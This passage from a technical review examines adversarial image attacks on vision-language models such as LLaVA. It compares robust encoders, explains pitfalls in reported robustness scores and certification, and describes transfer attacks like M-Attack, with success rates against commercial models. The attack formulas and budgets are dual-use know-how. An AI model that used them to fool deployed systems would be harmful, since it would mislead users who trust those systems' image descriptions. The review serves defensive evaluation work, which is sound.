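| AdvXL-G | 108.4 / 45.3 | 63.0 / 23.5 | 52.0 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 9.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 / 53.1 | 71.9 / 30.0 | 53.8 / 26.6 | 39.0 / 16.4 |
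| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 / 57.2 | 77.4 / 31.3 | 54.9 / 26.9 | 42.3 / 17.8 |

The attack budget is twice the one used to train FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴, and both lose most of their performance. FARE⁴ keeps about a sixth of its clean COCO score. AdvXLCLIP-H keeps nearly half, and its clean scores are almost the same as ordinary CLIP's, but it is also a larger model. The two AdvXLCLIP encoders differ by 0.3 points on OK-VQA, which is too small to be meaningful with 500 questions.

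This is a large improvement over the encoders of 2024, but models are still far from withstanding the attack. Even with the best encoder in the table, an attacker who changes each colour value by at most 8 steps can halve accuracy on OK-VQA and more than halve it on questions about text.

### Does the text or the scale matter?

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial pretraining on images with text is the critical factor, and that scale on images alone is not enough. The table gives good support for the first claim but less for the second.

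The best evidence comes from AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H. By their description, they differ mainly in the final training stage, adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The encoder that went through this stage scores worse in every column, with and without an attack, and its clean TextVQA accuracy is half that of the other. Training on class labels seems to discard information that LLaVA needs but a classifier doesn't, much as it did with TeCoA.

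The evidence for the claim about images alone is ViT-B/16, which was trained without any text and does worse than FARE⁴ on captions. But ViT-B/16 is also smaller than the AdvXL encoders and was trained on far fewer images. The comparison doesn't include an encoder adversarially trained on a web-sized collection of images without captions, which would be needed to separate the effect of text from that of scale.

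FARE⁴ and AdvXLCLIP-L are a fairer comparison because both have the same architecture as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder. AdvXLCLIP-L leads by 28.5 points on the average of the two caption datasets and by 11.7 points on the average of four question datasets. Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to FARE's loss, which keeps the new encoder's embeddings close to the original CLIP's and so limits how robust it can become. It is just as possible that FARE's two passes over ImageNet were too little training. Their term "plug-and-play" also suggests that they put FARE⁴ into an already trained LLaVA, while they trained a new LLaVA around AdvXLCLIP-L, and that could account for part of the gap.

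Training a LLaVA for every candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so they also propose a quick test. It fits a single matrix W that maps the candidate's output onto CLIP's embeddings, maximising the cosine similarity between them. The mapped encoder can then classify pictures with CLIP's text encoder, and the test attacks it with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did much better in this test than the classifiers trained only on ImageNet, and they did better in LLaVA too. However, only three of the tested encoders were also tried in LLaVA, so the results show that the test can tell very good candidates from poor ones, but not that it can rank similar ones.

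### Attacking LLaVA during its own training

The encoder is only one part of LLaVA, so an obvious next step is to train LLaVA to answer questions about attacked pictures. Malik and colleagues did this, using three steps of PGD at 4/255 on the token loss to attack the pictures. They trained the projection and the language model and kept the encoder frozen.

With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this lowered LLaVA's average caption score on clean pictures from 100.3 to 54.8 and its average question accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. It did not make the model more robust, and under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, the COCO score stayed at 1.3 and TextVQA accuracy at zero. Also attacking the pictures in LLaVA's first training stage, which trains only the projection, gave slightly higher clean scores but no more robustness.

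A likely reason is that the attack destroys the information before it reaches the parts being trained. If the encoder turns an attacked photograph of a bus into the features of a giraffe, no projection can recover the bus. The language model can still lower its loss by relying less on the picture and guessing from the question, which would also hurt its accuracy on clean pictures. Malik and colleagues conclude that a robust encoder is a prerequisite. Their experiment supports this only for a frozen encoder, because they report no run that trained the ordinary CLIP encoder on attacked images along with the rest of LLaVA.

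With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the average caption score under APGD-Ensemble from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy by about four points. On clean pictures, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. Many developers would not accept losing about four caption points on clean pictures to gain two on attacked ones. Training with five attack steps worked no better than training with three.

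Training the robust encoder along with the rest of the model lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. The encoder had apparently gained something from web-scale pretraining that this much shorter round of training damaged.

### AdPO and dual adversarial fine-tuning

Other recent methods keep FARE's convenience and look for a better loss. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, borrow theirs from preference optimisation, a way of training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. A small vision-language model describes a clean picture x and its attacked version z. The description of the clean picture, y₁, counts as the better answer, and that of the attacked picture, y₂, as the worse one. Training then minimises

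−log σ( β log [p(y₁ | x) / p₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [p(y₂ | z) / p₀(y₂ | z)] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before training, β is 0.1, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good description of the clean picture becomes more likely and when the bad description of the attacked picture becomes less likely.

This formula does not reward a correct description of the attacked picture, so AdPO adds a second term that makes y₁ more likely given z, with more weight on tokens the model already assigns high probability. Training changes only the image encoder, which can then be used in a larger model such as LLaVA-1.5.

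AdPO was trained with perturbations of up to 2/255. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 47.6 on COCO, compared with 31.0 for FARE². Its score on clean images was 115.3, almost the same as ordinary CLIP's. The attack ran APGD for 100 iterations against each of the five reference captions or answers, stopping early on images where it had already succeeded.

Liu and colleagues describe only the first part of APGD-Ensemble. They do not mention a single-precision stage or the targeted attacks on question-answering tasks. Yet all 36 of their scores for CLIP, TeCoA² and FARE² exactly match those of Schlarmann and colleagues, so the scores were almost certainly copied from that earlier paper, which ran every stage. If AdPO was tested with only the shorter attack, its reported lead over these models is too large.

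The results at larger budgets also look odd. AdPO's COCO score fell by 21 points between 2/255 and 4/255, by only 5 between 4/255 and 8/255, and by 22 between 8/255 and 16/255. An attack that searched poorly at 8/255 would produce this pattern.

Malik and colleagues ran their own tests of AdPO with APGD-Ensemble at 4/255 and 8/255. AdPO still beat FARE⁴, with and without an attack, but they describe both as "similarly limited". Unlike FARE, AdPO has no term that keeps its embeddings near CLIP's, but both were trained for two passes over ImageNet. Their similar results suggest that the amount of training explains why FARE falls behind at least as much as its loss does.

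*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) keeps FARE's loss and adds a second one based on captions. For each attacked picture, the method (DAFT) pulls the embedding towards the picture's own caption and pushes it away from whichever other caption in the batch is most similar to the attacked picture. A caption mentions much more than a class name does, so the encoder has to protect more of the picture's content.

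They claim to be the first to use captions in adversarial training in this way. A 2025 method by Waseda and colleagues already combined FARE's loss with a loss on captions, but it did not single out the most similar wrong caption.

DAFT's tests on LLaVA-1.5 use an untargeted L∞ attack at 2/255. In one example, the model with DAFT still identified a crane lifting concrete, while the models with TeCoA and FARE both described a giraffe. Wang and colleagues report higher robustness than earlier fine-tuning methods on classification, captioning and question answering. The budget is only a quarter of 8/255, so these results are of little use for comparing DAFT with AdvXLCLIP.

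### Targeted attacks

Robust encoders do much better when the attacker wants one particular sentence. The long targeted attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues ran in 2024 always succeeded on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP at 2/255. With FARE⁴, all 150 attempts failed, even at 4/255. (Zero successes in 150 attempts would still be unsurprising if the true rate were as high as 2%.)

Untargeted attacks at the same budget cut FARE⁴'s COCO score from 102.4 to 40.9. The attack can still move the embedding far enough to spoil a caption, but apparently not far enough to make the model produce an unrelated sentence, such as one about a stock market crash.

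At 8/255, that protection mostly disappears. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 iterations of APGD for each of three target captions on 25 pictures. Targeted attacks on FARE⁴ "again become largely successful", while both versions of LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed them. They also call FARE⁴'s resistance at lower budgets partial, a weaker result than in 2024. Their test differed from the 2024 one in using other target captions and a retrained FARE⁴ that takes larger pictures, with 2.25 times as many values to attack.

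The success of a targeted attack depends heavily on which encoder is attacked. Liu and colleagues made 100 attempts on each encoder at a perturbation limit of 4/255, using target strings such as "An earthquake is about to happen". All 100 attempts succeeded against ordinary CLIP, 3 against FARE² and none against AdPO. The difference between FARE² and AdPO is too small to rank them.

However, attacks on AdPO often worked when the target was close to what the picture showed. In one example, a woman holds a white frisbee and the attack makes the model call it a plate. In another, the model describes people walking down a busy street as playing on it. A user would notice a sudden output about an earthquake, but might well believe that the frisbee was a plate. Tests that use only far-fetched target strings therefore make robust encoders look safer than they are.

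### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Training at a larger budget makes an encoder more robust and less accurate on clean pictures. These are the scores of Schlarmann and colleagues for LLaVA-1.5:

| Encoder | COCO, no attack | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, no attack | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 10.9 |
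| TeCoA² | 98.4 | 30.3 | 24.1 | 8.8 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 9.3 |

On COCO, FARE⁴ scores 7.5 points lower than FARE² without an attack and 9.9 points higher under attack. On TextVQA, it scores 4.3 points lower without an attack and only 1.8 points higher under attack.

Adversarial training generally harms the reading of text in images most. Compared with ordinary CLIP, FARE⁴ loses 11% of the clean COCO score but 26% of the clean TextVQA accuracy, and TeCoA⁴ loses 44% of the clean TextVQA accuracy. An encoder trained to ignore slight changes in pixels probably also ignores some of the fine strokes that make up small letters. Losses this large seem avoidable, since AdvXLCLIP-L lost only 9% of ordinary CLIP's TextVQA accuracy in tests by Malik and colleagues.

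Captions also become vaguer or wrong. In an example from Liu and colleagues, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP describes a clean photograph as a tray with a sandwich and french fries. With FARE, it captions the same photograph "A table of food", and with TeCoA, it describes a motorcycle in front of a wooden fence.

Some of the mistakes are hallucinated objects. The POPE benchmark measures these by asking whether a given object is in the picture. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model confirms. In Malik and colleagues' tests on unattacked pictures, LLaVA scored 86.4 with ordinary CLIP, 77.1 with FARE⁴ and 74.3 with Sim-CLIP⁴. If half of the objects are present, a model that always says "yes" scores 66.7, so switching from ordinary CLIP to FARE⁴ loses almost half of LLaVA's lead over that baseline.

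Adversarial training of LLaVA raised AdvXLCLIP-L's score from 83.4 to 84.8, but lowered its captioning and question-answering scores on clean images. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues measured 84.5 for ordinary CLIP, 83.7 for AdPO, 80.8 for FARE² and 75.9 for TeCoA.

For a company whose users rarely meet an attacked picture, the accuracy lost on clean pictures matters more than the robustness gained. FARE⁴ would make its product worse at reading signs and receipts every day. The AdvXLCLIP encoders lose little accuracy on clean pictures, but they don't fit into a finished model, so the company would have to train its vision-language model again.

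### Newer open models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and open models have improved a lot since then. Liu and colleagues also applied FARE and AdPO to Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, which don't use CLIP's encoder:

| Model | Training | COCO, no attack | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, no attack | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | original | 124.3 | – | 79.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | FARE | 118.5 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
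| Qwen2.5-VL | AdPO | 124.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 37.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | original | 124.5 | – | 78.2 | – |
| InternVL3.5 | FARE | 117.4 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | AdPO | 124.4 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 36.4 |

FARE also impairs text reading in better models, lowering their TextVQA accuracy on clean images by 14 to 16 points. The scores under attack are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues give neither the attack nor ε for these tests. The score of 78.3 could reflect a robust encoder, a small ε or a short search.

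They also report no attacked scores for the original models. The undefended LLaVA's scores drop to almost zero under a strong attack. If the undefended Qwen2.5-VL had kept a COCO score of 50 in this test, the attack would be too weak to show much about the defended versions. A result comparable with LLaVA's would need attacked scores for the original model, a stated ε, and the later stages of APGD-Ensemble as well as the first.

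## How should a reported robustness number be read?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an untried attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed. Suppose model A keeps 40% accuracy under an attack and model B keeps 30%. The true values lie between 0 and 40% for A and between 0 and 30% for B, so B could be more robust. Concluding that A is more robust requires assuming that the attack missed about as many vulnerable images on A as on B. That assumption is least safe when one model has a defence that interferes with gradients, which is why such defences need to be tested with adaptive attacks.

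### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can alter the answer, so certified accuracy is a lower bound. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe randomised smoothing, the certification method that scales best to large networks. It replaces the model's single answer with a vote. The user makes many copies of the picture, adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the picture hardly affects the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the winning answer has a probability p above one half, no change with an L2 norm below

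R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester counts votes and uses the Clopper-Pearson method to find a value that p exceeds with high confidence.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all of 10,000 noisy copies produce the same answer. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 99.93%, and the certified radius R is 0.80. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 has an L2 norm of 1, and raising every value of a 336 × 336 picture by 1/255 has a norm of 2.3, so the certificate covers neither. Covering every change of up to 4/255 per colour value would require a radius of 9.1 and noise with a σ of about 2.8, which would obscure the picture.

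The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the original model. Each certificate normally takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs, though Seferis and colleagues argue that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer would reduce the radius only slightly. The reduction is larger when the copies agree almost perfectly. In the example, 100 copies would give a radius of only 0.38.

Written answers need one more step, because two sentences can differ and mean the same thing. Seferis and colleagues have a second language model judge each answer, for instance as harmful or harmless, and count the judgements as votes. If the judge errs at rate e in both directions, and q is the share of answers it calls harmless, the true share is

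p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the judge is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless answers, its error rate e is below one half, and the share q that it labels harmless is above one half, then the true harmless share p is at least q, and the tester can ignore the judge's errors. This may not hold when the errors are asymmetric. For example, if 45% of the answers are harmless and the judge's only mistake is to label 20% of the harmful ones harmless, it will count 56% as harmless, and the procedure could certify a harmless majority that doesn't exist.

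### One encoder, two scores

Certificates for models like LLaVA are still rare, so readers mostly have to compare attack results. Two papers tested LLaVA-1.5 with FARE⁴ at 4/255, and their scores are far apart:

| | Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) | Malik and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Several stages, several reference answers | One APGD run, one reference answer |
| FARE⁴ encoder | Trained at 224 pixels | Retrained at 336 pixels |
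| FARE⁴ on COCO, no attack | 102.4 | 108.69 |
| FARE⁴ on COCO, 4/255 | 40.9 | 67.22 |
| FARE⁴ on VQAv2, 4/255 | 30.5% | 40.94% |
| Undefended CLIP on VQAv2, 4/255 | 0.0% | 28.40% |

The weaker attack could account for the whole 26-point difference between FARE⁴'s COCO scores in 2024 and 2026, so it would be wrong to conclude that FARE⁴ became more robust. When Malik and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on their retrained encoder at 8/255, the single run left a COCO score of 48.55 and the multi-stage attack left 17.91, a gap of 31 points. The resolution and the random sample of 500 photographs also changed, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

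Comparing scores across columns can produce misleading rankings. Undefended CLIP's 28.40% in the later paper is only slightly below FARE⁴'s 30.5% in the earlier one, which would wrongly suggest that adversarial training barely helped. Similarly, ViT-B/16, the classifier adversarially trained only on ImageNet, scored 53.46 on COCO in the later paper. That is higher than FARE⁴'s 40.9 from 2024, but FARE⁴ scored 67.22 under the same attack as ViT-B/16.

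The name of a defence doesn't identify a model either. TeCoA's developers released a small CLIP encoder trained at 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues trained their own version with the same architecture, budget and number of forward and backward passes, then attacked both at 1/255 on ImageNet. The developers' model kept 35.8% accuracy and the retrained one kept 53.2%. The developers had trained for ten epochs with two attack steps per picture, while Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two epochs with ten steps. A later paper that claims to beat "TeCoA" by ten points may have beaten only the weaker model.

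Scores from a single table are safer to compare, provided one team attacked all the models in the same way and on the same images. Anyone who proposes a new defence should rerun the attack on older defences instead of copying their published scores.

### An average that includes a coin toss

Even within one table, an average can be misleading. Schlarmann and colleagues tested zero-shot classification on 13 datasets besides ImageNet, and FARE⁴ had the highest average robust accuracy at 4/255, half a point above TeCoA⁴. That average includes PCAM, a two-class dataset on which FARE⁴ scores at chance level with or without an attack (50.2% at 4/255).

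Undefended CLIP scored slightly higher on clean PCAM pictures, at 52.0%, but its answers depend on the picture, so the attack could reduce its accuracy to zero.

TeCoA⁴ was also at chance on clean PCAM pictures but fell to 44.0% at 4/255. The 6.2 points between the two encoders on this dataset, divided by 13, make up nearly all of FARE⁴'s lead in the average:

| Average robust accuracy at 4/255 | FARE⁴ | TeCoA⁴ |
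|---|---|---|
| All 13 datasets | 32.4% | 31.9% |
| Without PCAM | 31.0% | 30.9% |
| Without PCAM and EuroSAT | 32.8% | 33.1% |

Without PCAM, the lead is less than 0.1 points. The last row also leaves out EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes on which FARE⁴ scored 11.1% under attack, and this puts TeCoA⁴ ahead. Someone who picks datasets after seeing the results can therefore get either ranking. A fairer rule is to exclude, before running any attack, the datasets on which a model does no better than chance on clean images. This rule removes PCAM but keeps EuroSAT, where both encoders scored well above the 10% expected by chance without an attack, and it leaves the two encoders level at 4/255.

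At 2/255, FARE⁴'s advantage is real. It leads by 3.6 points with PCAM and by 3.7 without it.

### Sampling error

Attacks are slow, so most studies of vision-language models test a few hundred pictures per dataset. If a model answers a share p of n random pictures correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a reported 30% on 500 pictures, the margin of error is 4 points. The 30% is a strict upper bound on robust accuracy only for those 500 pictures. For the dataset they came from, robust accuracy is probably no higher than about 34%. The margin falls to 2.8 points with 1,000 pictures and to 2 points with 2,000.

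Averages over many datasets are more precise. FARE⁴'s average over 13 datasets, with 1,000 pictures each, has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, which is still larger than FARE⁴'s half-point lead over TeCoA⁴.

Testing two models on the same pictures makes a comparison more precise. Suppose A gets 150 of 500 pictures right under attack and B gets 165, a difference of 3 percentage points. If each model were tested on its own random sample, the margin of error on the difference would be 5.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If both were tested on the same pictures, only the pictures that one model got right and the other got wrong would matter. If B alone was right on 30 pictures and A alone on 15, the margin is 2.6 points, and the difference is probably real.

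The formula doesn't work for CIDEr, which can give one caption a score of 0 and another far above 100. A tester can instead draw new sets of 500 from the tested pictures, allowing repeats, and see how much the average score varies. Robustness papers rarely report this variation, although a CIDEr difference of two or three points may be just noise.

Results on targeted attacks need special care because the samples are small. Schlarmann and colleagues tried each target string on 25 pictures. An attack with a true success rate of r fails on all 25 with probability (1 − r)²⁵, which stays above 5% for any r up to 11%. A rate of 11% would be enough for an attacker who can use any of a hundred pictures.

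The limit of about 2% from all 150 attempts on FARE⁴ applies only to the success rate averaged across strings, and success can depend heavily on the string. At 4/255, the attacks on LLaVA with TeCoA² succeeded in 3 of 25 attempts with the string about a stock market crash and in none with the one about dangerous vaccines. The overall rates of 3.3% for TeCoA² and 2.0% for FARE² come from five and three successes, which are too few to rank the encoders.

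### Success rates and answers without a picture

With clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r, and assuming that the attack never corrects a wrong answer, the two possible success rates of an attack are

- over all pictures: 1 − r
- over pictures first answered correctly: (c − r) / c

The choice of which pictures to count can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 80% to 50% and another's from 40% to 30%. The attack success rate over all pictures is 50% for the first model and 70% for the second, so the first seems more robust. The rates over only the pictures each model first answered correctly are 37.5% and 25%, so the second seems more robust.

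Both calculations are legitimate. The first measures how often the model is wrong under attack, and the second measures only the damage the attack does. Readers can work out either one if a paper gives c and r. For VQA, the paper also has to specify whether "answered correctly" means full credit or any credit.

VQA scores under attack should also be compared with the model's score without the pictures, because a model can answer many questions from the text alone. Bananas are usually yellow, and someone who says "yes" to every yes-or-no question will often be right. A tester can measure this by replacing every picture with a grey rectangle. Suppose a model scores 75% with the real pictures, 40% with grey ones and 45% under attack. The pictures add 35 points, and the attack removes 30 of them, even though the model keeps more than half of its original score.

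Robust accuracy can fall below the grey score because an untargeted attack also works against the answer the model would guess from the question alone. This is how undefended LLaVA could fall to 0.0% on VQAv2. At budgets of 128/255 or more, the attacker can turn any picture grey, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed the grey score.

### When does a smaller drop mean more robustness?

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared two undefended models, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions from VQAv2. Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger image encoder and passes image features to the language model through cross-attention layers. The attack was untargeted PGD in half precision, with 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. In the table, "drop" is the loss in percentage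 points and "share lost" is that loss divided by clean accuracy.

| ε | LLaVA accuracy | Drop | Share lost | Llama accuracy | Drop | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | – | – | 42.8% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 | 8% | 36.2% | 6.6 | 15% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 6.8 | 8% | 32.4% | 10.4 | 24% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 | 10% | 33.0% | 9.8 | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 | 12% | 36.2% | 6.6 | 15% |
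| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 | 23% | 37.4% | 5.4 | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 | 41% | 31.4% | 10.2 | 25% |

(Llama's clean accuracy was 41.6% in the run at 255/255, so its last drop starts from there.)

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust in this set-up, particularly at large budgets, because its accuracy dropped less. They suggest that its cross-attention layers and much larger training set may be the reason. Even taken at face value, the table doesn't support this conclusion well. Llama's accuracy fell more than LLaVA's at 4/255 and 8/255, and Llama lost a larger share of its original accuracy at every budget up to 16/255. LLaVA gave more correct answers at every budget.

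Llama's low clean score makes its drop under attack harder to interpret. Meta reports 75.2% on VQAv2, but Fox and colleagues measured 42.8%. They attribute the gap mainly to their set-up, such as the prompt format or image preprocessing, and argue that it matters little because they were interested in the change under attack. But Llama can lose at most 42.8 points, while LLaVA can lose 87.4. The questions Llama still got right may also include many that it could answer without the picture, and attacking the picture does less harm to those answers.

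The scoring rule also hides damage because it gives full credit if the model's answer matches any one of the human answers, or if one contains the other as a string of letters. "Unknown" contains "no", so it counts as correct whenever one person answered "no".

The attack was weak, however. True robust accuracy can't rise as the perturbation budget grows, but Llama's measured accuracy rose by 5 points between 4/255 and 128/255. LLaVA's accuracy was 80.6% at 4/255, while the multi-stage attack of Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, also with an undefended CLIP encoder, to 0.0% on the same dataset and at the same budget. The language models differ in size and the scoring rules differ too, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of 80 points. The loss may be part of the reason the attack was weak. Fox and colleagues' formula for it includes the picture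 and the question but no reference answer, so it is unclear which text the attack was meant to make less likely.

Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one attack and could not search its settings thoroughly. Under a strong attack, both models might score close to zero, and LLaVA would then have the larger drop simply because its score started higher. The experiment does show that both models are vulnerable, since every wrong answer the attack produced is a real failure.

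A smaller drop in accuracy is good evidence of greater robustness if the models have similar clean accuracy, the attack is strong against both, and the difference between the drops exceeds the sampling error. If the clean accuracies are far apart, a tester can restrict the comparison to questions that both models answer correctly on clean pictures. Each model then starts at 100%, so the drop, the share lost and the final accuracy all give the same ranking.

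### What a report must state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a robustness score:

- **Model:** the exact weights, the encoder's input size, the prompt and the numerical precision.
- **Threat model:** the norm and ε, whether ε applies before or after resizing, and what the attacker knows about the defence.
- **Attack:** the loss, step rule, iterations, restarts, reference answers or target strings, and the checks that the tester made for a weak attack.
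- **Pictures:** how many there were, how the tester chose them, whether the clean score and every model's attacked score come from the same ones, and the margin of error.
- **Scores:** clean and attacked results for each model, including an undefended one, with the scoring rule and the denominator of any success rate.
- **Baseline:** the score for a constant label, a grey picture or shuffled captions, depending on the task.
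- **Attacked images:** the saved files, so that others can confirm the failures without repeating the search.

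## Do images made against one model fool another?

Outsiders can't run PGD on a closed model because its weights are secret. They can send it many slightly different pictures and work from its answers, but this is slow. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) say that forcing a chosen label on a classifier that returns only labels takes 5,000 to 50,000 queries, which a provider can limit or notice. Outsiders can instead use a transfer attack, in which they make the picture using an open model and then try it on the closed one. The search then needs no queries to the closed model, so the risk to closed models depends largely on how often such pictures work.

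A modest success rate can be enough for an attacker. If one image in ten transfers, about five out of 50 will work, and the attacker can find them with 50 ordinary-looking uploads.

### Two models with the same encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues tested transfer by giving LLaVA the COCO images that their multi-stage attack had produced against OpenFlamingo at 4/255. LLaVA has a different language model and a different connection between image and text, but the same CLIP encoder. Its CIDEr score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on the transferred ones, compared with 3.1 under a direct attack. The transferred images therefore caused about 80% of the drop that a direct attack caused. In the other direction, images made against LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3, about 90% of the drop from a direct attack.

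Images made against OpenFlamingo are more likely to fool another model if the two share an image encoder, because the encoder passes the same damaged features to both. Some of the damage doesn't carry over, probably because the attack also exploits quirks of OpenFlamingo's language model.

Replacing LLaVA's encoder with a robust one stopped these attacks almost entirely:

| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Pictures made on OpenFlamingo | Pictures made on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | Direct attack |
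|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | – | 3.1 |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 | 102.5 | 105.7 | 30.3 |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 115.9 | 115.5 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 93.5 | 95.7 | 35.3 |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 108.8 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

The robust encoders score 3 to 7 points higher on transferred pictures than on clean ones. The transfer scores cover only 500 pictures, which may have been easier to caption than the whole dataset used for the clean scores. The attack itself is very unlikely to have improved the captions. A clean score on the same 500 pictures would show whether the transferred perturbations did any harm.

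Changing only the encoder between the model that produced the images and the model that received them protects LLaVA (fourth column), while changing nearly everything except the encoder barely does (CLIP row of the third column). The encoder therefore seems to matter more than the rest of the model. But the replacement encoders are also adversarially trained, so separating the effect of that training from the effect of changing the encoder would require testing an ordinary encoder that isn't CLIP.

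### Why white-box and transfer scores rank models differently

FARE⁴ scores highest under a direct attack, and FARE² scores highest under a transfer attack. TeCoA⁴ ranks second of the four robust encoders under a direct attack and last under a transfer attack.

If the transferred perturbation has no effect on a model, the model's score under attack is its clean score on those pictures. The four robust encoders rank in the same order in the third column as in the column without an attack. A white-box score measures how much the best perturbation found for a model lowers its performance. A transfer score also depends on how closely the model resembles the surrogate, so a model can score well just because it differs from the surrogate.

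Which score is more relevant depends on what the attacker can get. Schlarmann and colleagues made the pictures only on models with ordinary CLIP, but they have published their robust encoders. An attacker who suspects that a company uses FARE² can download it and make the pictures on that. Many of those pictures should work, for the same reason that pictures transfer between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA. The range of 93.5 to 115.9 therefore applies only to an attacker with the wrong surrogate. Someone choosing between FARE² and FARE⁴ on this evidence alone would be assuming that attackers won't find out which encoder is in use.

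### Attacks on commercial models

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which encoders the leading commercial models use. Transfer attacks on them mostly try to change what the picture seems to show. The attacker picks a second picture, x*, and pushes the embedding of the first one towards it, on several surrogate encoders φ₁ to φₘ at once:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: (1/m) Σⱼ cos(φⱼ(x + δ), φⱼ(x*))

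Yunqing Zhao and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with AttackVLM, which used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, as surrogates. They found that aiming at another picture's embedding works better than aiming at a text's embedding. But AttackVLM almost always fails on current commercial models.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that failed perturbations looked much like uniform noise, with few recognisable details of the target picture. Their attack, M-Attack, matches randomly chosen parts of the pictures instead of always matching the whole. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models, because the search had overfitted to the surrogates. The strongest attack on a surrogate is therefore not necessarily the one that transfers best.

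Li and colleagues attacked 100 pictures, using three public CLIP models as surrogates. They had the commercial model caption both the attacked picture and the target picture, and a language model scored how similar the captions were. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. They also labelled each target picture with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many of them the commercial model's answer matched.

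| Model | Success at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 | At least one keyword, 16/255 | All keywords, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% | 31% | 3% |

The perturbation budget matters much more for transfer than for a direct attack on an undefended model, which usually succeeds at 4/255 or less. The headline transfer results required 16/255, four times the budget at which Schlarmann and colleagues say an attentive user could notice the change.

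The success rates also count only answers that resemble the target. When older attacks failed on Gemini 2.0, 45% to 76% of the answers were vague, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". An attacker who only wants to spoil the answer may do better than these rates suggest.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved M-Attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* and tested it on models released in 2026. They again used 100 image pairs at 16/255, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. For AttackVLM, the table gives the best result from three surrogates.

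| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| AnyAttack | 28% | 19% | 31% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| FOA-Attack | 44% | 45% | 87% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2, two more surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% |

Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra only with AttackVLM would conclude that transfer attacks hardly ever work on it. As with white-box attacks, a low success rate depends as much on the attack as on the model. But even with M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Astra's answer matched all of the target's keywords in only 20% of cases, and at 4/255 every attack that Zhao and colleagues tried remained weak on the two GPT models.

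Small differences in the table mean little, because a rate of 60% measured on 100 pairs has a margin of error of almost 10 points. In a separate experiment in the same paper, M-Attack-V2 reached 68% on GPT-6 Astra.

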